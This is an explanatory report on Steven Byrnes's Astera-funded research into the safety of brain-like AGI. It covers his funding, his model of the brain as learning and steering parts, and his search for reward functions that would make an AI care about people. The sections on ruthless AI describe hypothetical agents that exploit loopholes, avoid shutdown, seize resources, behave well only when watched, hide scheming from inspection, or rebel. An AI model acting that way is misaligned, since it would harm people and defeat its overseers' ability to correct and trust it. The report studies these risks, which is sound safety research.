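# Astera Institute's funding of Steven Byrnes's research on the safety of brain-like AI

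## Who funds Steven Byrnes, and on what terms

The Astera Institute, a private foundation in California, has funded Steven Byrnes's research since August 2022. Byrnes is a physicist in the Boston area who works full-time on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and do the full range of things people can. He studies brain-like AGI, which would learn by the same principles as the human brain. Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes hopes nobody will soon, but he treats it as a scenario to prepare for.

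Byrnes's CV lists a physics doctorate at Berkeley, three years of postdoctoral work at Harvard, and a job from 2015 to 2021 at Draper, a nonprofit research laboratory near Boston, where he worked on projects including atomic clocks, satellites and brain-computer interfaces. He took up AGI safety as a hobby around 2018 and was blogging about it by 2019, teaching himself neuroscience along the way.

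Jed McCaleb and Seemay Chou founded and funded Astera in 2020 to back ideas that don't clearly fit existing markets, institutions or funding systems. McCaleb is an early cryptocurrency entrepreneur who co-founded the organization behind the Stellar payment network and started Vast, which is building a commercial space station. Chou is a molecular biologist who runs the company Arcadia Science. Astera's *Leadership* page lists McCaleb as chief executive for "Neuro & AGI", since the foundation also runs its own AGI research. Astera took in about $1.8 billion in contributions between 2020 and 2022 and held $2.6 billion in assets at the end of 2024, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Astera Institute*.

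### The problem Byrnes works on

Today's leading AI systems are large language models (LLMs), which developers first train to predict text and then usually train further. Byrnes thinks brain-like AGI would have more in common with the game-playing programs of the 2010s, which learned by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. The rule that sets the number is called the reward function. For AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess and Go, the rule was roughly "plus one if you win the game".

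Byrnes argues that the brain has a reward function too. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Brain-like AGI and why it's Dangerous (with Steven Byrnes)*, he said it probably includes positive reward for eating when hungry, negative reward for a stubbed toe or a punch in the face, and something about other people that is not yet worked out.

This picture leads to a safety problem, because whoever invents brain-like AGI will have to write a reward function in its source code. While the system is weak, the developers can work by trial and error, as they always have. They can try an obvious rule, switch the program off when it misbehaves, and try again. Byrnes expects this approach to fail catastrophically once the system is capable enough. From then on, people would depend on the AGI having good motives. Alignment means making an AI's motivations the ones its designers intend, and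 Byrnes knows of no reward function that would reliably achieve it. Some candidates, such as a reward for a growing bank balance, are plainly bad. Others look good until someone works through the consequences. He wants a usable answer to be in the literature before the developers look for one.

Byrnes's research matters most if LLMs do not reach AGI first. He guesses that they will level off short of it, but he defines AGI strictly, as systems that could run the world without us. Because he might be wrong, he does not ask LLM safety researchers to switch topics. He argues that his work should be funded because the field should prepare for both possibilities, and far fewer people are preparing for brain-like AGI.

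In *My AGI safety research*, a review dated 4 December 2026, Byrnes describes the main danger he is working on as the same one he had in mind as a hobby blogger in 2019. So each funder paid for him to work on an agenda he already had.

### From a donor lottery to Astera

Byrnes's first funding came in 2021, when he announced on the forum LessWrong that a sponsor had, "out of the blue", given him a grant to work on AGI safety full-time for a year. He thanked Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher who later founded the evaluation group METR, and the donor lottery of the Centre for Effective Altruism, a nonprofit that promotes evidence-based giving. Until then he had done his research in "little bits of time squeezed between work and kids".

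In a donor lottery, many people pay into a common pot, and a random draw picks one of them to decide which cause gets all of it. Each person's chance of winning is proportional to what they paid in. Someone who puts $1,000 into a $100,000 pot has a 1% chance of directing $100,000, so on average they direct $1,000, the same as if they had given the money away directly. The advantage is that only the winner needs to investigate where to give. Spending weeks on this makes little sense for each of a hundred small donors, but it makes good sense for one person with the whole pot, who can then look at unusual candidates. Byrnes, a physicist with a blog and a plan to read neuroscience, was such a candidate. He was not the only one, as another researcher welcomed him under the announcement to the "small family of people funded by Beth".

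Byrnes started full-time work in March 2021, so the grant year ran until about March 2022. Astera was his next funder, and in an acknowledgement he thanks McCaleb and Astera for support "since August 2022". On the podcast he also put the grant in 2021 and the job at Astera in 2022. Some accounts mistakenly put the start of Astera's support in 2021, perhaps because Byrnes's CV has a single entry from March 2021 that covers both the grant and Astera.

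Byrnes finished the first version of his best-known work, a fifteen-part introduction to brain-like AGI and its dangers, before Astera began supporting him. He started posting it in January 2022, one part a week, which puts the last part in the spring.

| Period | What paid for Byrnes's time | What he published |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2021 | His job at Draper; research in spare hours | Blog posts on AGI safety |
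| March 2021 to about March 2022 | The one-year grant from Barnes and the donor lottery | Roughly the first half of the fifteen-part series, from January 2022 |
| About March to July 2022 | Not publicly documented | The rest of the series |
| August 2022 onwards | Astera | Revisions of the series; a theory of human social instincts (2024); work on reward functions (2025) |

That leaves about five months without a named source of money. The CV lists only "grant funding" before Astera, which could mean a first grant that lasted longer than planned, or a second one. Savings could also have covered part of the period. Astera did not pay for the first version of the series, which began under Barnes's grant, but it has paid for Byrnes's later revisions, including changes to the opening part as late as June 2026.

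### What the fellowship involves

Astera's *Foundation* page lists Byrnes as one of three fellows. The other two are Randy O'Reilly, a neuroscientist at the University of California, Davis, who builds computer models of how brain areas learn, and Michael Nielsen, a pioneer of quantum computing who now writes about how science could improve. Byrnes is the only one whose stated subject is AI safety. Astera describes fellows as exceptional thinkers or creatives who need "flexibility and time". It picks them only occasionally and typically supports them for several years so that they can pursue their projects with "maximum autonomy".

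Byrnes works from Boston, while Astera is based in Emeryville, and he describes his work as mostly independent reading and research. His choice of topics reflects that independence. He spent most of 2024 on neuroscience, decided that the returns were diminishing, and turned in 2025 to the alignment problem itself, where he found progress much slower. In January 2025 he spent a week on the genetics of personality after reading a book over the winter break, and he says that work has since been useful. When he set out his plans for 2026, he invited anyone who disagreed with them to write to him and explain why.

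This kind of freedom suits a problem where nobody knows the right next step. It also leaves outsiders with little to check the work against, since Astera has published no milestones or end date for Byrnes. He has written his own reviews for 2022, 2024, 2025 and 2026, which are the closest thing to progress reports.

Astera may employ a second alignment researcher, Seth Herd, whom Byrnes calls his "coworker". Herd appears on neither Astera's list of fellows nor the older, longer list of leaders and fellows on its *Team* page. But neither list covers the whole staff, so Astera could well employ him.

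### What Astera pays

Neither Byrnes's salary at Astera nor the size of the 2021 grant is public. American private foundations must file a yearly return, Form 990-PF, naming their officers and the five highest-paid employees who are not officers. The data ProPublica extracted from Astera's returns includes the other two fellows, O'Reilly and Nielsen, every year from 2022 to 2024, but does not include Byrnes in any year. In 2024, O'Reilly earned about $350,000 and Nielsen about $270,000.

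Byrnes's absence from the employees listed on Astera's 2023 and 2024 returns puts a rough upper limit on his pay. The lowest-paid of the five employees listed earned $220,206 on the 2023 return and $205,831 on the 2024 return. If Byrnes was an employee, as his remark that Astera "hired" him suggests, he probably earned no more than these amounts. The limit does not apply if Astera paid him as a contractor. Even at the limit, his pay would have been about 0.2% of the $96 million that Astera disbursed for charitable purposes in 2024.

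Astera's residency programme is only a loose comparison, because residents are not fellows. In *Astera Residency Cohort*, a notice on an open-hardware forum, Jenny relayed the foundation's first call for applicants, which offered a year in Emeryville on a salary of $125,000 to $250,000, with the chance to request a team budget as well. A salary for Byrnes in the lower two-thirds of that range would be consistent with the tax returns, but no firmer estimate is available.

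### Why the work appears on forums

Byrnes publishes nearly everything on LessWrong and on the Alignment Forum, a related site for research on AI alignment. Most foundations that fund science would find this odd, but it fits Astera's policy that its "time and funds will never go toward journal publications" and that everything it funds must be published openly. Astera reasons that science depends on people building on each other's work, and that current publishing practices leave much of that work unavailable or unusable.

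Byrnes has his own reasons for publishing on the forums. In a comment on Manifund, a website for funding charitable projects, he wrote that he sometimes considers peer-reviewed journals for his safety ideas but decides against them every time he thinks it through. He has also considered moving to a personal newsletter. He stays on the forums for the discussion under his posts, which he finds far more productive than anywhere else on the internet because the readers share enough background to argue patiently and in depth. He compares it to the letters of earlier scientists, including Darwin's 7,500. He also says he could not have entered the field without the two sites, and in 2023 he gave $3,250 to the organization that runs them. Astera's rule has therefore probably not kept him from doing anything he wanted to do.

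The forums provide some of the scrutiny that peer review would. Herd found a critical mistake in a draft of Byrnes's 2025 posts on social drives, and Byrnes rethought and rewrote them. Sharmake Farah, a persistent sceptic in the comments, prompted two further posts. Both had more effect than many journal referees do. But forum readers are self-selected, and most of them already take the danger from AGI seriously. A journal editor would look for a neuroscientist who thinks Byrnes's whole model of the brain is wrong, whereas on the forums such a critic has no duty to comment. This is a real gap because the work relies so heavily on neuroscience.

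Both Astera and Byrnes also limit their openness. Astera commits on its *AI Safety* page to weighing possible harms before it releases code or results. Byrnes declined on the podcast to explain what he thinks LLMs lack. He said that sharing the idea would be pointless if he is wrong and could help someone build AGI sooner if he is right. He concentrates instead on parts of the brain that he considers important for safety but not particularly important for building AGI.

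Several people also told Byrnes that they wanted to cite the fifteen-part series but could not, or would not, put a forum post in a bibliography. In 2025 he turned the series into a 200-page PDF and posted it on a preprint server, where researchers share papers without going through a journal.

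## The brain as a learning part and a steering part

*Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), the series Byrnes turned into that PDF, covers neuroscience in six of its fifteen parts. He wants to know what the builders of brain-like AGI could copy from the brain and what they would have to decide for themselves. He thinks most of the brain is a general learning system, and a much smaller part determines what a person wants. He presents this as his current opinion because he thinks neuroscientists never reach a consensus on anything.

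The PDF has since grown to 225 pages. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* announced a round of changes in January 2026. Byrnes added a survey of who agrees with his main hypothesis about the brain, a gentler introduction to the part readers found hardest, a warning about relying on tools that inspect an AI's internals, and a call for research on reward functions. He kept the basic division of the brain into a learning part and a steering part.

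### Learning from scratch

The model depends on a definition in the second part, *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*. A piece of the brain learns from scratch if its signals at first help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through what it learns during the animal's life. An untrained neural network fits the definition, because its random settings produce useless output until training changes them. So does an empty flash drive, which holds nothing useful until someone writes to it. The definition excludes reflexes that work at birth, and Byrnes's example is a circuit in the mouse brainstem that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a diving bird, and makes the mouse run.

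This claim is weaker than the claim that the mind begins as a blank slate. Genes can still specify the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and how fast each region learns. Even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 patches of brain would fit the claim, as long as each patch began with no useful content. Not everything learned from scratch comes from the outside world. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell whether a song is good but cannot produce one. A learning circuit could find the song by trial and error, and people would still call the result innate behaviour.

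Brain plasticity, meaning any lasting change in the brain's circuits, is broader still. In the mouse hypothalamus, a small region that regulates drives such as hunger, one circuit makes a mouse more aggressive if the mouse keeps winning fights. Byrnes compares this to a counter in a video game. The circuit stores perhaps a single number, whereas a system that learns from scratch may adjust millions and would probably work better if it were bigger.

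### Where Byrnes draws the line

Byrnes proposes that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch. He calls this part the Learning Subsystem and the rest the Steering Subsystem.

| | Learning Subsystem | Steering Subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the brain | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
| Main parts | Cortex (including the hippocampus), striatum, amygdala, cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
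| At the start of life | Useless until it learns | Already working |
| Main job | Modelling the world, planning, predicting | Innate reactions and reward |

The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, and the striatum beneath it make up about 80% of the brain's volume. The cerebellum, at the back of the head, adds about 10%. The first version of the series put the total at 96%, but Byrnes lowered it in 2024 after deciding he had been wrong to include two deeper structures, the thalamus and the pallidum.

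In the third part, *Two subsystems*, Byrnes uses this division to explain why the brain processes some senses twice. Visual information goes to both the visual cortex and a separate processor in the brainstem, and taste and smell have similar pairs. Byrnes disagrees with the neuroscientist David Linden, who has cited this duplication as evidence of clumsy evolution. The visual cortex may well learn to recognize expanding dark shapes, but the neurons that do so will differ from mouse to mouse, so the genome cannot connect them to the escape reflex in advance. The reflex needs a detector in a fixed location, which the brainstem supplies. The cortex is still useful because it can learn patterns that evolution could not have built in, such as the smell of one particular tree.

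### From a thought to an action

The same difficulty arises with ideas. No gene can specify which neurons will come to represent "lunch", yet people's mouths water when they think about lunch. Byrnes explains this with learned predictors called thought assessors, which convert thoughts into signals that innate circuits can use.

1. The cortex produces a thought, which could be a plan, a memory or a sight. What people perceive and know limits the options, so someone at a desk in Boston cannot sincerely think that they are diving off Madagascar.
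2. Thought assessors, mainly in the striatum and amygdala, predict what the thought implies. There may be hundreds or thousands of them, each predicting a different signal, such as a sweet taste, goosebumps or the release of a stress hormone. One predicts what Byrnes calls valence, an overall verdict on whether the thought is good or bad.
3. The Steering Subsystem combines these predictions with its own information about pain, hunger, tastes and dangerous sights. It then triggers bodily reactions and sets the actual valence, which acts as a reward when it reflects new evidence, such as food in the mouth.
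4. A thought with positive valence persists and can drive movement. If the valence is negative, the cortex drops the thought and tries another.
5. The Steering Subsystem sends each assessor the value it should have predicted, and the assessor adjusts to come closer next time. The cortex also learns to produce thoughts that earn a better valence.

Byrnes illustrates the loop with someone who is cold and goes upstairs for a sweater. The reward comes at the end, when innate circuits detect warmth and soft fabric. During the thirty seconds on the stairs, those circuits receive no evidence either way, so the Steering Subsystem feeds the assessor's optimistic prediction back as the actual valence, which keeps the person climbing. Once the sweater is on, the Steering Subsystem overrides the prediction with its own value, and the assessor learns from any difference.

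An experiment with rats shows why a single prediction of "good" or "bad" would not be enough. The rats learned that a cue meant an unpleasantly salty taste. When experimenters later made them short of salt, the rats were immediately drawn to the cue, even though they had only had bad experiences with it. In Byrnes's model, the valence assessor still predicts something bad, while another assessor predicts salt. The Steering Subsystem also receives signals that the body is short of salt, so it overrides the prediction of something bad.

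### The comparison with reinforcement learning

In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished* (May 2022), Byrnes likened the safety-relevant parts of this design to "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning". The model predicts consequences, such as getting wet after jumping into a lake. The actor chooses what to think or do, and the critic predicts how well that choice will turn out. In the brain, the cortex is roughly the model and the actor together, and the thought assessors are the critic. A standard critic produces a single number, the value, but Byrnes's version produces many predictions at once.

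A small example, which is not Byrnes's own, shows how a critic learns. An animal notices a cue, walks to some food and eats it. Eating earns a reward of 1 and the other steps earn nothing. Each step *s* has a value V(*s*), the reward the critic expects from there on, and all values start at zero. The learning rate is 0.5, so each update closes half the gap between the old prediction and the new evidence. There is no discounting, which means that later rewards count as much as immediate ones. The critic updates the steps in order:

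V(*s*) := V(*s*) + 0.5 × (reward + V(next) − V(*s*))

Nothing follows eating, so V(next) is zero there.

| After trial | V(cue) | V(walk) | V(eat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.875 |

In the first trial, only eating gains value. In the second, walking gains 0.5 × (0 + 0.5 − 0) = 0.25, because it leads to eating, which now has value. In the third, the cue first gains value, rising to 0.125. With more trials, all three values would approach 1, and the cue alone would make the animal expect food.

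This method, called temporal-difference learning, moves value back only one step per trial. Byrnes points out that if each step in the brain lasted 0.3 seconds, a person would need about ten million holidays to learn to plan one a month ahead. He thinks people learn faster than this because some thoughts last. The idea "I'm getting lunch" is active both on the bus to the restaurant and at the first bite, so an assessor can link it to food after a single meal.

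The critic in his model also differs from the textbook critic, which predicts the sum of all future rewards. Byrnes's critic predicts roughly the next verdict that the Steering Subsystem will reach on its own evidence. When there is only one reward, as in the example, the two predictions are the same. Byrnes prefers his version because people do not remember a stubbed toe that hurt for forty seconds as twice as bad as one that hurt for twenty.

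### The evidence for learning from scratch

Byrnes's most direct argument starts from the hypothesis that all of the cortex runs more or less the same algorithm. If one algorithm handles vision, language, movement and planning in the adult cortex, learning is an obvious candidate for the source of the differences. Engineers already train one kind of neural network to produce text, images, music or robot movements, depending on the data. Byrnes adds that the three-layered and six-layered types of cortex shade into each other gradually, which he would expect from one algorithm with different settings but not from two unrelated ones. The argument depends on the cortex being uniform, however, and neuroscientists disagree about how uniform it is.

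Newborns provide a test of Byrnes's hypothesis, which implies that the Steering Subsystem controls everything useful that babies do without having learned it. He cites Blumberg and Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over slowly during the first year and beyond. Their view fits his hypothesis well, but newborns' behaviour is hard to interpret. Researchers have argued for decades about whether newborns imitate an adult who sticks out a tongue, because flashing lights and bursts of music also make babies stick out their tongues. Babies may also have learned things in the womb, and Byrnes says he does not know which experiments to trust.

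Byrnes finds another clue in the granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in a huge number of combinations. If their fine wiring is random, other neurons must learn what the output means before they can use it. The human genome is too small to list the connections of the cerebellum's roughly 50 billion granule cells one by one. It holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is under a fifth of a bit per cell. A short genetic rule could still produce an orderly pattern across billions of cells, so this does not prove that the wiring is random. Fruit flies provide better evidence, because genetically identical flies have different wiring in the equivalent cells. He is not sure that this holds for vertebrates.

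Byrnes's confidence comes mainly from working with the hypothesis. For years he has assumed it is true and tried to explain facts about psychology and the brain within its limits. He expected a false assumption to lead to dead ends, but he keeps finding explanations he considers elegant. This is a fair reason for him to continue, but it should persuade other people less, because he both invents and judges the explanations.

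### Objections from neuroscience

In his 2026 survey of opinion, Byrnes lists the Astera fellow Randy O'Reilly, who has explicitly endorsed a cortex that learns from scratch, as a likely supporter of the hypothesis. Byrnes lists as opponents the psychologists Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who hold that evolution equipped the mind with specialized innate modules, and the cognitive scientist Joshua Tenenbaum. Byrnes agrees with them that evolved behaviour matters a great deal, but places its source in the hypothalamus and brainstem.

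Byrnes thinks separate pathways for learned and innate responses fit the evidence better than others' description of evolution as a kind of pretraining, which would give the cortex useful abilities before an animal learns anything. Fruit flies and the worm *C. elegans* both seem to have these two pathways for smell, although he says he is no expert on the worm. He also criticizes well-known 2019 papers by Tony Zador and by Blake Richards and colleagues for discussing learning across the whole brain without considering that the cortex and brainstem might differ completely.

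The most detailed challenge came from a commenter on the second part, who asked why evolution would leave the cortex without a head start. The commenter argued that edges have existed for as long as eyes have, so an animal would benefit from a visual cortex that could detect them from the beginning. Byrnes replied that random wiring would prevent this. The commenter answered that the wiring between layers of the cortex is not random, and that neurons in the visual cortex respond to edges at particular angles even in animals that have never seen anything.

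Byrnes then asked whether this was still true without retinal waves, bursts of activity that sweep across the eye before it opens and could serve as practice data. The commenter conceded that blocking the waves disrupts the cortex about as badly as being born without eyes. This supports Byrnes's hypothesis, since it suggests that the early abilities depend at least partly on learning. It also makes the hypothesis harder to test, because an ability present at birth no longer counts against it unless researchers can rule out learning in the womb.

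The commenter also doubted that any animal has time to learn everything from nothing. Byrnes replied that a system can learn from scratch and still have helpful biases in its design. His example was convolutional networks, image-recognition programs that start with random settings but have a built-in tendency to look for local patterns. The commenter accepted this and raised a harder problem. A learning rule could, in principle, set every connection to its adult value in the first step. Such a brain would technically learn from scratch, yet contain as much innate knowledge as one fully wired at birth.

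This shows that the definition alone cannot support Byrnes's conclusions about AI. They also depend on the claim that nobody can tell in advance which neurons will represent which idea. In the comments on *The “short-term predictor”*, the fourth part of the series, Byrnes recalled a possible partial exception in the fruit fly, where some predictor neurons seem to receive inputs that bypass the random mixing. Evolution could have wired part of their response in advance. He argued that almost everything important in the series would hold anyway, because the brain would still need a learning algorithm and signals to train it.

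### How the model differs from the triune brain

*Two subsystems* acknowledges that dividing the brain into a small innate part and a large learning part resembles the "triune brain", a theory that Paul MacLean and Carl Sagan popularized in the 1960s and 1970s. The paper calls that theory "rubbish". The theory held that evolution added an emotional brain around a reptilian core, and later a rational neocortex on top, but the earliest vertebrates already had precursors of all three layers half a billion years ago. Byrnes thinks his two subsystems are at least that old, and that both have grown more elaborate since.

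Byrnes also traces every desire ultimately to innate drives in the Steering Subsystem, whereas the popular model attributes noble aims to the new brain and crude urges to the old one. In his account, a hunger striker's wish for freedom depends on innate drives just as the wish to eat does, though less directly, through learned ideas.

Jeff Hawkins, a technology entrepreneur who studies the cortex, also divides the brain in two, but he sees much less danger in building AI on the brain's principles. He argues that a copy of the neocortex would have no goals and would be about as dangerous as a map. Byrnes agrees that a neocortex alone would have no goals, but he objects that nobody plans to build only that, because without motives it would do nothing useful. The safety of the complete system depends on the steering part, which Hawkins says little about.

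### What a programmer would have to write

The programmers of brain-like AGI could not avoid the problem by leaving the reward function blank. Byrnes notes that MuZero, a game-playing program that learns its own model of the game, would behave randomly for ever if its reward were always zero.

Developers also cannot write "cure Alzheimer's disease" into the reward function, for the same reason that the genome cannot wire a reflex to the visual cortex. The AGI would build its own unlabeled concepts as it learned, and early in training it might have no concept of Alzheimer's. Some researchers hope to find the right concept later by examining the system's internals. Byrnes supports this work but warned in the 2026 revision against depending on it. There could be millions of concepts to check, and they would keep changing as the AGI learned. A company that repeatedly paused its system for inspection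 could also lose to a less careful competitor.

Developers would have to decide which drives to write. Byrnes expects that AGI would need a few for its intelligence to develop at all, such as curiosity and perhaps an interest in human language. He thinks a competent researcher might get these right within a few attempts. But he argues that a system could become intelligent without the drives behind kindness and guilt, because some sociopaths are highly capable and understand ethics well but are not moved by it. Nobody yet knows how the brain produces these drives, or which invented substitute would be safe. Developers who wrote only the drives needed for intelligence could therefore have a working AGI before anyone knew how to make it care about people.

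## Which reward function would make an AI care about people

Much of Byrnes's work at Astera concerns these missing drives. He argues that a brain-like AGI without them would be ruthless. He has tried to find out what reward function its developers could write instead, mainly by asking how the brain makes people care about each other.

### Why a capable agent would be ruthless

A ruthless agent, in Byrnes's sense, has no concern of its own for whether people live or die, and it lies or steals whenever that serves its goals. He expects this of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person, unless someone invents a way to prevent it. He gives his reasons in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026) and *RL & search is a terrifying way to build AGI (an FAQ)* (July 2026), where RL stands for reinforcement learning. They come down to five premises:

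1. An AI that can run a company for years or found a new science does not choose its actions at random. Something in its design must find actions that work.
2. Only two methods do this in practice. The AI can search for actions that lead to an outcome it wants, or it can imitate skilled people.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people already know, so a superintelligence would have to search for outcomes.
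4. Reinforcement learning and planning algorithms find whatever scores best on their objective, including actions the programmers never intended.
5. Nobody knows how to write an objective in code that would make such an agent care about people.

Programmers have seen the loophole-seeking in premise 4 for decades. In one case Byrnes cites, a graduate student used simulated evolution to produce a program that played five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. The program won by default by requesting moves so far away that its opponent crashed. Byrnes worries about the same behaviour in an agent that can plan in the real world, because almost any goal is easier to reach if nobody can switch the agent off and it controls plenty of resources. The game examples are good evidence that these algorithms exploit loopholes, but weaker evidence about which goals an agent that understands people would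 develop, since the tic-tac-toe program had no representation of people.

One commenter asked why there should be only two methods (premise 2). For example, developers could let a humanlike AI think for a very long time and train its successor on the best results. Byrnes replied that mistakes would enter the training data and compound with each round until the system got worse. He added that if another route to superintelligence existed, he would probably have heard of people working on it. This second reply is weak because his own scenario depends on an algorithm nobody has discovered yet.

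Byrnes defends the limit on imitation (premise 3) by imagining millions of AIs sealed in a box for thousands of years. To develop new sciences, they would need a way to decide which ideas to keep, and he thinks this has to depend on whether the ideas achieve something. Learning from that test would gradually replace the character the AIs had copied from people. A commenter suggested that developers could keep training the AIs' character throughout, and that the AIs could judge new lessons by their existing values, as people do. Byrnes holds that enough learning from any fixed objective would override the original niceness. But this would not necessarily follow if character training remained a constant share of the updates.

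Another objection to premise 4 draws on human evolution. A commenter argued that people who only pretend to care about their friends tend to get found out, so evolution favoured real kindness. The commenter thought developers could apply the same pressure more effectively, because they can watch everything an AI does and inspect its internals. Byrnes answered that evolution tried out different reward functions over countless lifetimes, whereas AI developers write one and train with it. They could not afford millions of full-scale training runs to search for a better one. Within a single run, a clever agent could behave well whenever people might be watching. Inspection might expose its scheming, but repeating the same training would produce the same scheming, and penalizing the suspicious thoughts would train the agent to hide them.

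Byrnes accepts that training does not produce perfect maximizers, and that an AGI might want a mixture of things. He doesn't find this reassuring, because an AGI that wanted paperclips, staples and other office supplies would be as dangerous as one that wanted only paperclips.

The remaining question is whether anyone could write a better objective (premise 5). Byrnes tests proposed objectives by putting "ruthlessly maximize" in front of them. An agent rewarded for each press of an "approve" button, for example, could kidnap the supervisor's children to make the supervisor keep pressing it. Using a trained AI model as the judge also fails, because a strong optimizer finds bizarre inputs that the model scores highly.

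### Would a cautious AI be safe?

A commenter on Byrnes's later *Notes* proposed a different answer, which William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley developed in *Risk-Averse AIs*. Developers would train AIs to prefer a small, certain gain to a gamble on taking over the world. Byrnes replied with an example in which a rogue superintelligence from another company threatens everyone. A cautious AI can either give people honest advice about the threat or rebel and deal with it on its own.

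Suppose that rebellion succeeds with probability *r* and honest advice with probability *p*. If the advice works, the AI survives and receives $500. If either option fails, it gets nothing, which has a value of zero. With U for the value the AI places on an outcome, it prefers honesty when

*p* × U(survival and $500) > *r* × U(control of everything).

A very cautious AI values control of everything only slightly more than survival and $500. The condition then becomes roughly *p* > *r*, and caution cannot lower the threshold further. Byrnes set *r* at 50% and doubted that honest advice would work that often. If a weaker AI had a 5% chance of rebelling successfully, advice would only have to work slightly more than 5% of the time. Caution might therefore help early on but stop helping as AIs became more powerful. The commenter answered that there need not be a rogue AI if every developer trained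 its AIs this way, but that would require worldwide adoption.

Byrnes concedes that none of the arguments that AI would be ruthless is conclusive, though he considers the one based on training very strong. He also accepts the most obvious counterexample, which is that people learn by reinforcement and make plans, yet most are not ruthless. He takes this as a sign that a solution probably exists, and that it lies in the brain's unusual reward function.

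### Planting a desire or growing one

Byrnes has worked with two types of plan since at least 2022. He described one in 2023 in *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI*. The developers would let the AGI learn about the world until it had a concept such as human flourishing. They would then find the pattern of activity that represents the concept, without having to define it in code, and adjust the critic to give that pattern a strongly positive value. The AGI would then be drawn to plans that brought human flourishing to mind.

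The weakness of this plan is that the AGI keeps learning. Its idea of flourishing might be clear enough in a world like today's, but it would have to expand to cover new technologies, such as digital copies of people, and the AGI might then want something its developers never intended. Byrnes gave this as his main concern in his 2025 review. He was also uneasy about relying on a kind of motivation that no agent has ever had.

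The other type of plan is to write a reward function modelled on human social instincts, so that the AGI develops its own concern for people as it learns. Byrnes prefers this approach because at least a few people turn out wise and kind. He does not want to copy the bloodlust and status-seeking that are also part of human nature, so he needs to know which parts of the reward function produce compassion and how they work.

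### How the brain could reward compassion

A reward for compassion runs into the problem of unlabeled concepts again, because the Steering Subsystem has no direct way of knowing that a person is thinking about a friend, let alone that the friend is sad. Byrnes proposed a solution in *Neuroscience of human social instincts: a sketch* (2024):

1. Innate detectors respond to signs of another person, such as a face, a way of walking, a voice or a soft touch.
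2. A thought assessor learns to predict when these detectors will respond. After that, just thinking about an absent friend can set off the same reaction.
3. People learn concepts for their own feelings and reuse them for other people's. Imagining a friend's delight briefly activates the concept of delight, so the thought assessors signal pleasure.
4. The Steering Subsystem receives this signal at the same moment as the reaction to another person. From the combination, it can treat the pleasure as the friend's and issue a reward.

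Byrnes originally called the reaction to another person a "flag", but in 2026 he renamed it the "social attention reflex", by analogy with the reflex that makes people turn towards a sudden noise. Both reflexes are fast, involuntary and brief. The brevity matters because the brain has to keep switching between its own feelings and its guesses about someone else's.

Byrnes calls the mechanism that produces the reward the "compassion / spite circuit". It has an innate setting that is positive for friends and negative for enemies, so a friend's pleasure feels good and a friend's pain feels bad, while the reverse is true for an enemy. The effect also varies in strength. People care more about the approval of someone who excites them, which he attributes to the bodily arousal they feel when thinking about that person.

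In 2025, Byrnes divided the circuit's output into four rewards, depending on whether the other person is a friend and whether that person is thinking about you:

| | The other person has a feeling | The other person has a feeling about you |
|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: you want them to be happy | Approval Reward: you want them to think well of you |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: you want them to suffer | Provocation Reward: you want to pick a fight |

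Approval Reward can work even when nobody else is there. People imagine how someone they admire would react, and the thought is pleasant or unpleasant in itself. Over time this becomes pride in being a certain kind of person. Some people try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. Since no one can manipulate a cartoon character into approving of them, Byrnes thinks this kind of pride gives an agent much less reason to seize power.

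Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviorist" if it depends only on what an agent does and what happens in the world. Under such a function, a rule against lying turns into a rule against getting caught. He considers the brain's reward function unusual because its social rewards depend partly on what a person is thinking, so a lie can feel shameful even if nobody discovers it.

### What the same rewards would do in an AGI

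At the end of 2025, Byrnes still did not know what would happen if an AGI had these instincts. He spent four months on the question in 2026 and published his answers in July, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*. In it, he argues both sides, using an imaginary optimist and pessimist.

Byrnes would leave out the two rewards for enemies, most simply by fixing the circuit's setting at "friend". An AGI without spite could still oppose bullies out of sympathy for their victims. But if an AGI understands other people by briefly simulating their feelings, one that has never felt spite might understand it poorly. He suggests that it may need a very small amount of spite, perhaps only during training.

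Sympathy Reward would be dangerous by itself. An AGI that cared only about making people feel good might strap everyone to a table on a heroin drip. Byrnes wants Approval Reward to counteract this by making the AGI proud of respecting what people actually want. Sympathy would have to be strong enough to have an effect, but not so strong that it overwhelmed this pride. He argues that a workable range should exist, but admits that his argument isn't conclusive and that he doesn't know where the range is.

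The AGI would also need to care about the right beings. If its detectors were too narrow, it could be as indifferent to people as people are to bacteria. If they were too broad, it could waste resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes would tune the detectors to people alone and rely on people's wishes to protect animals.

Byrnes's biggest worry in 2025 was that social instincts might work only in agents that live at human speed, in a human society, among others of comparable power. An AGI would have none of these restraints. He used himself as an example: when he is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. A superintelligence could make plans in which getting caught was practically impossible, so the same feeling might not stop it.

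Byrnes decided that fear of other people's disapproval did not explain his honesty. He worries about getting caught in a lie even when the other person would hardly mind, yet he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He concluded that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and that such pride can survive a large imbalance of power, but only under certain conditions. The evidence for this is thin, because it rests mostly on his own introspection and he has never had the power of a superintelligence. Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew, his example of a powerful person who stayed "sane and humble", did not have absolute power either, as Byrnes acknowledges.

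### When should the reward stop shaping desires?

Byrnes realized in 2025 that his two plans were points on a spectrum of how long and how thoroughly the reward function keeps shaping what the AGI wants. He calls this shaping "sculpting", and either too much or too little of it can cause problems.

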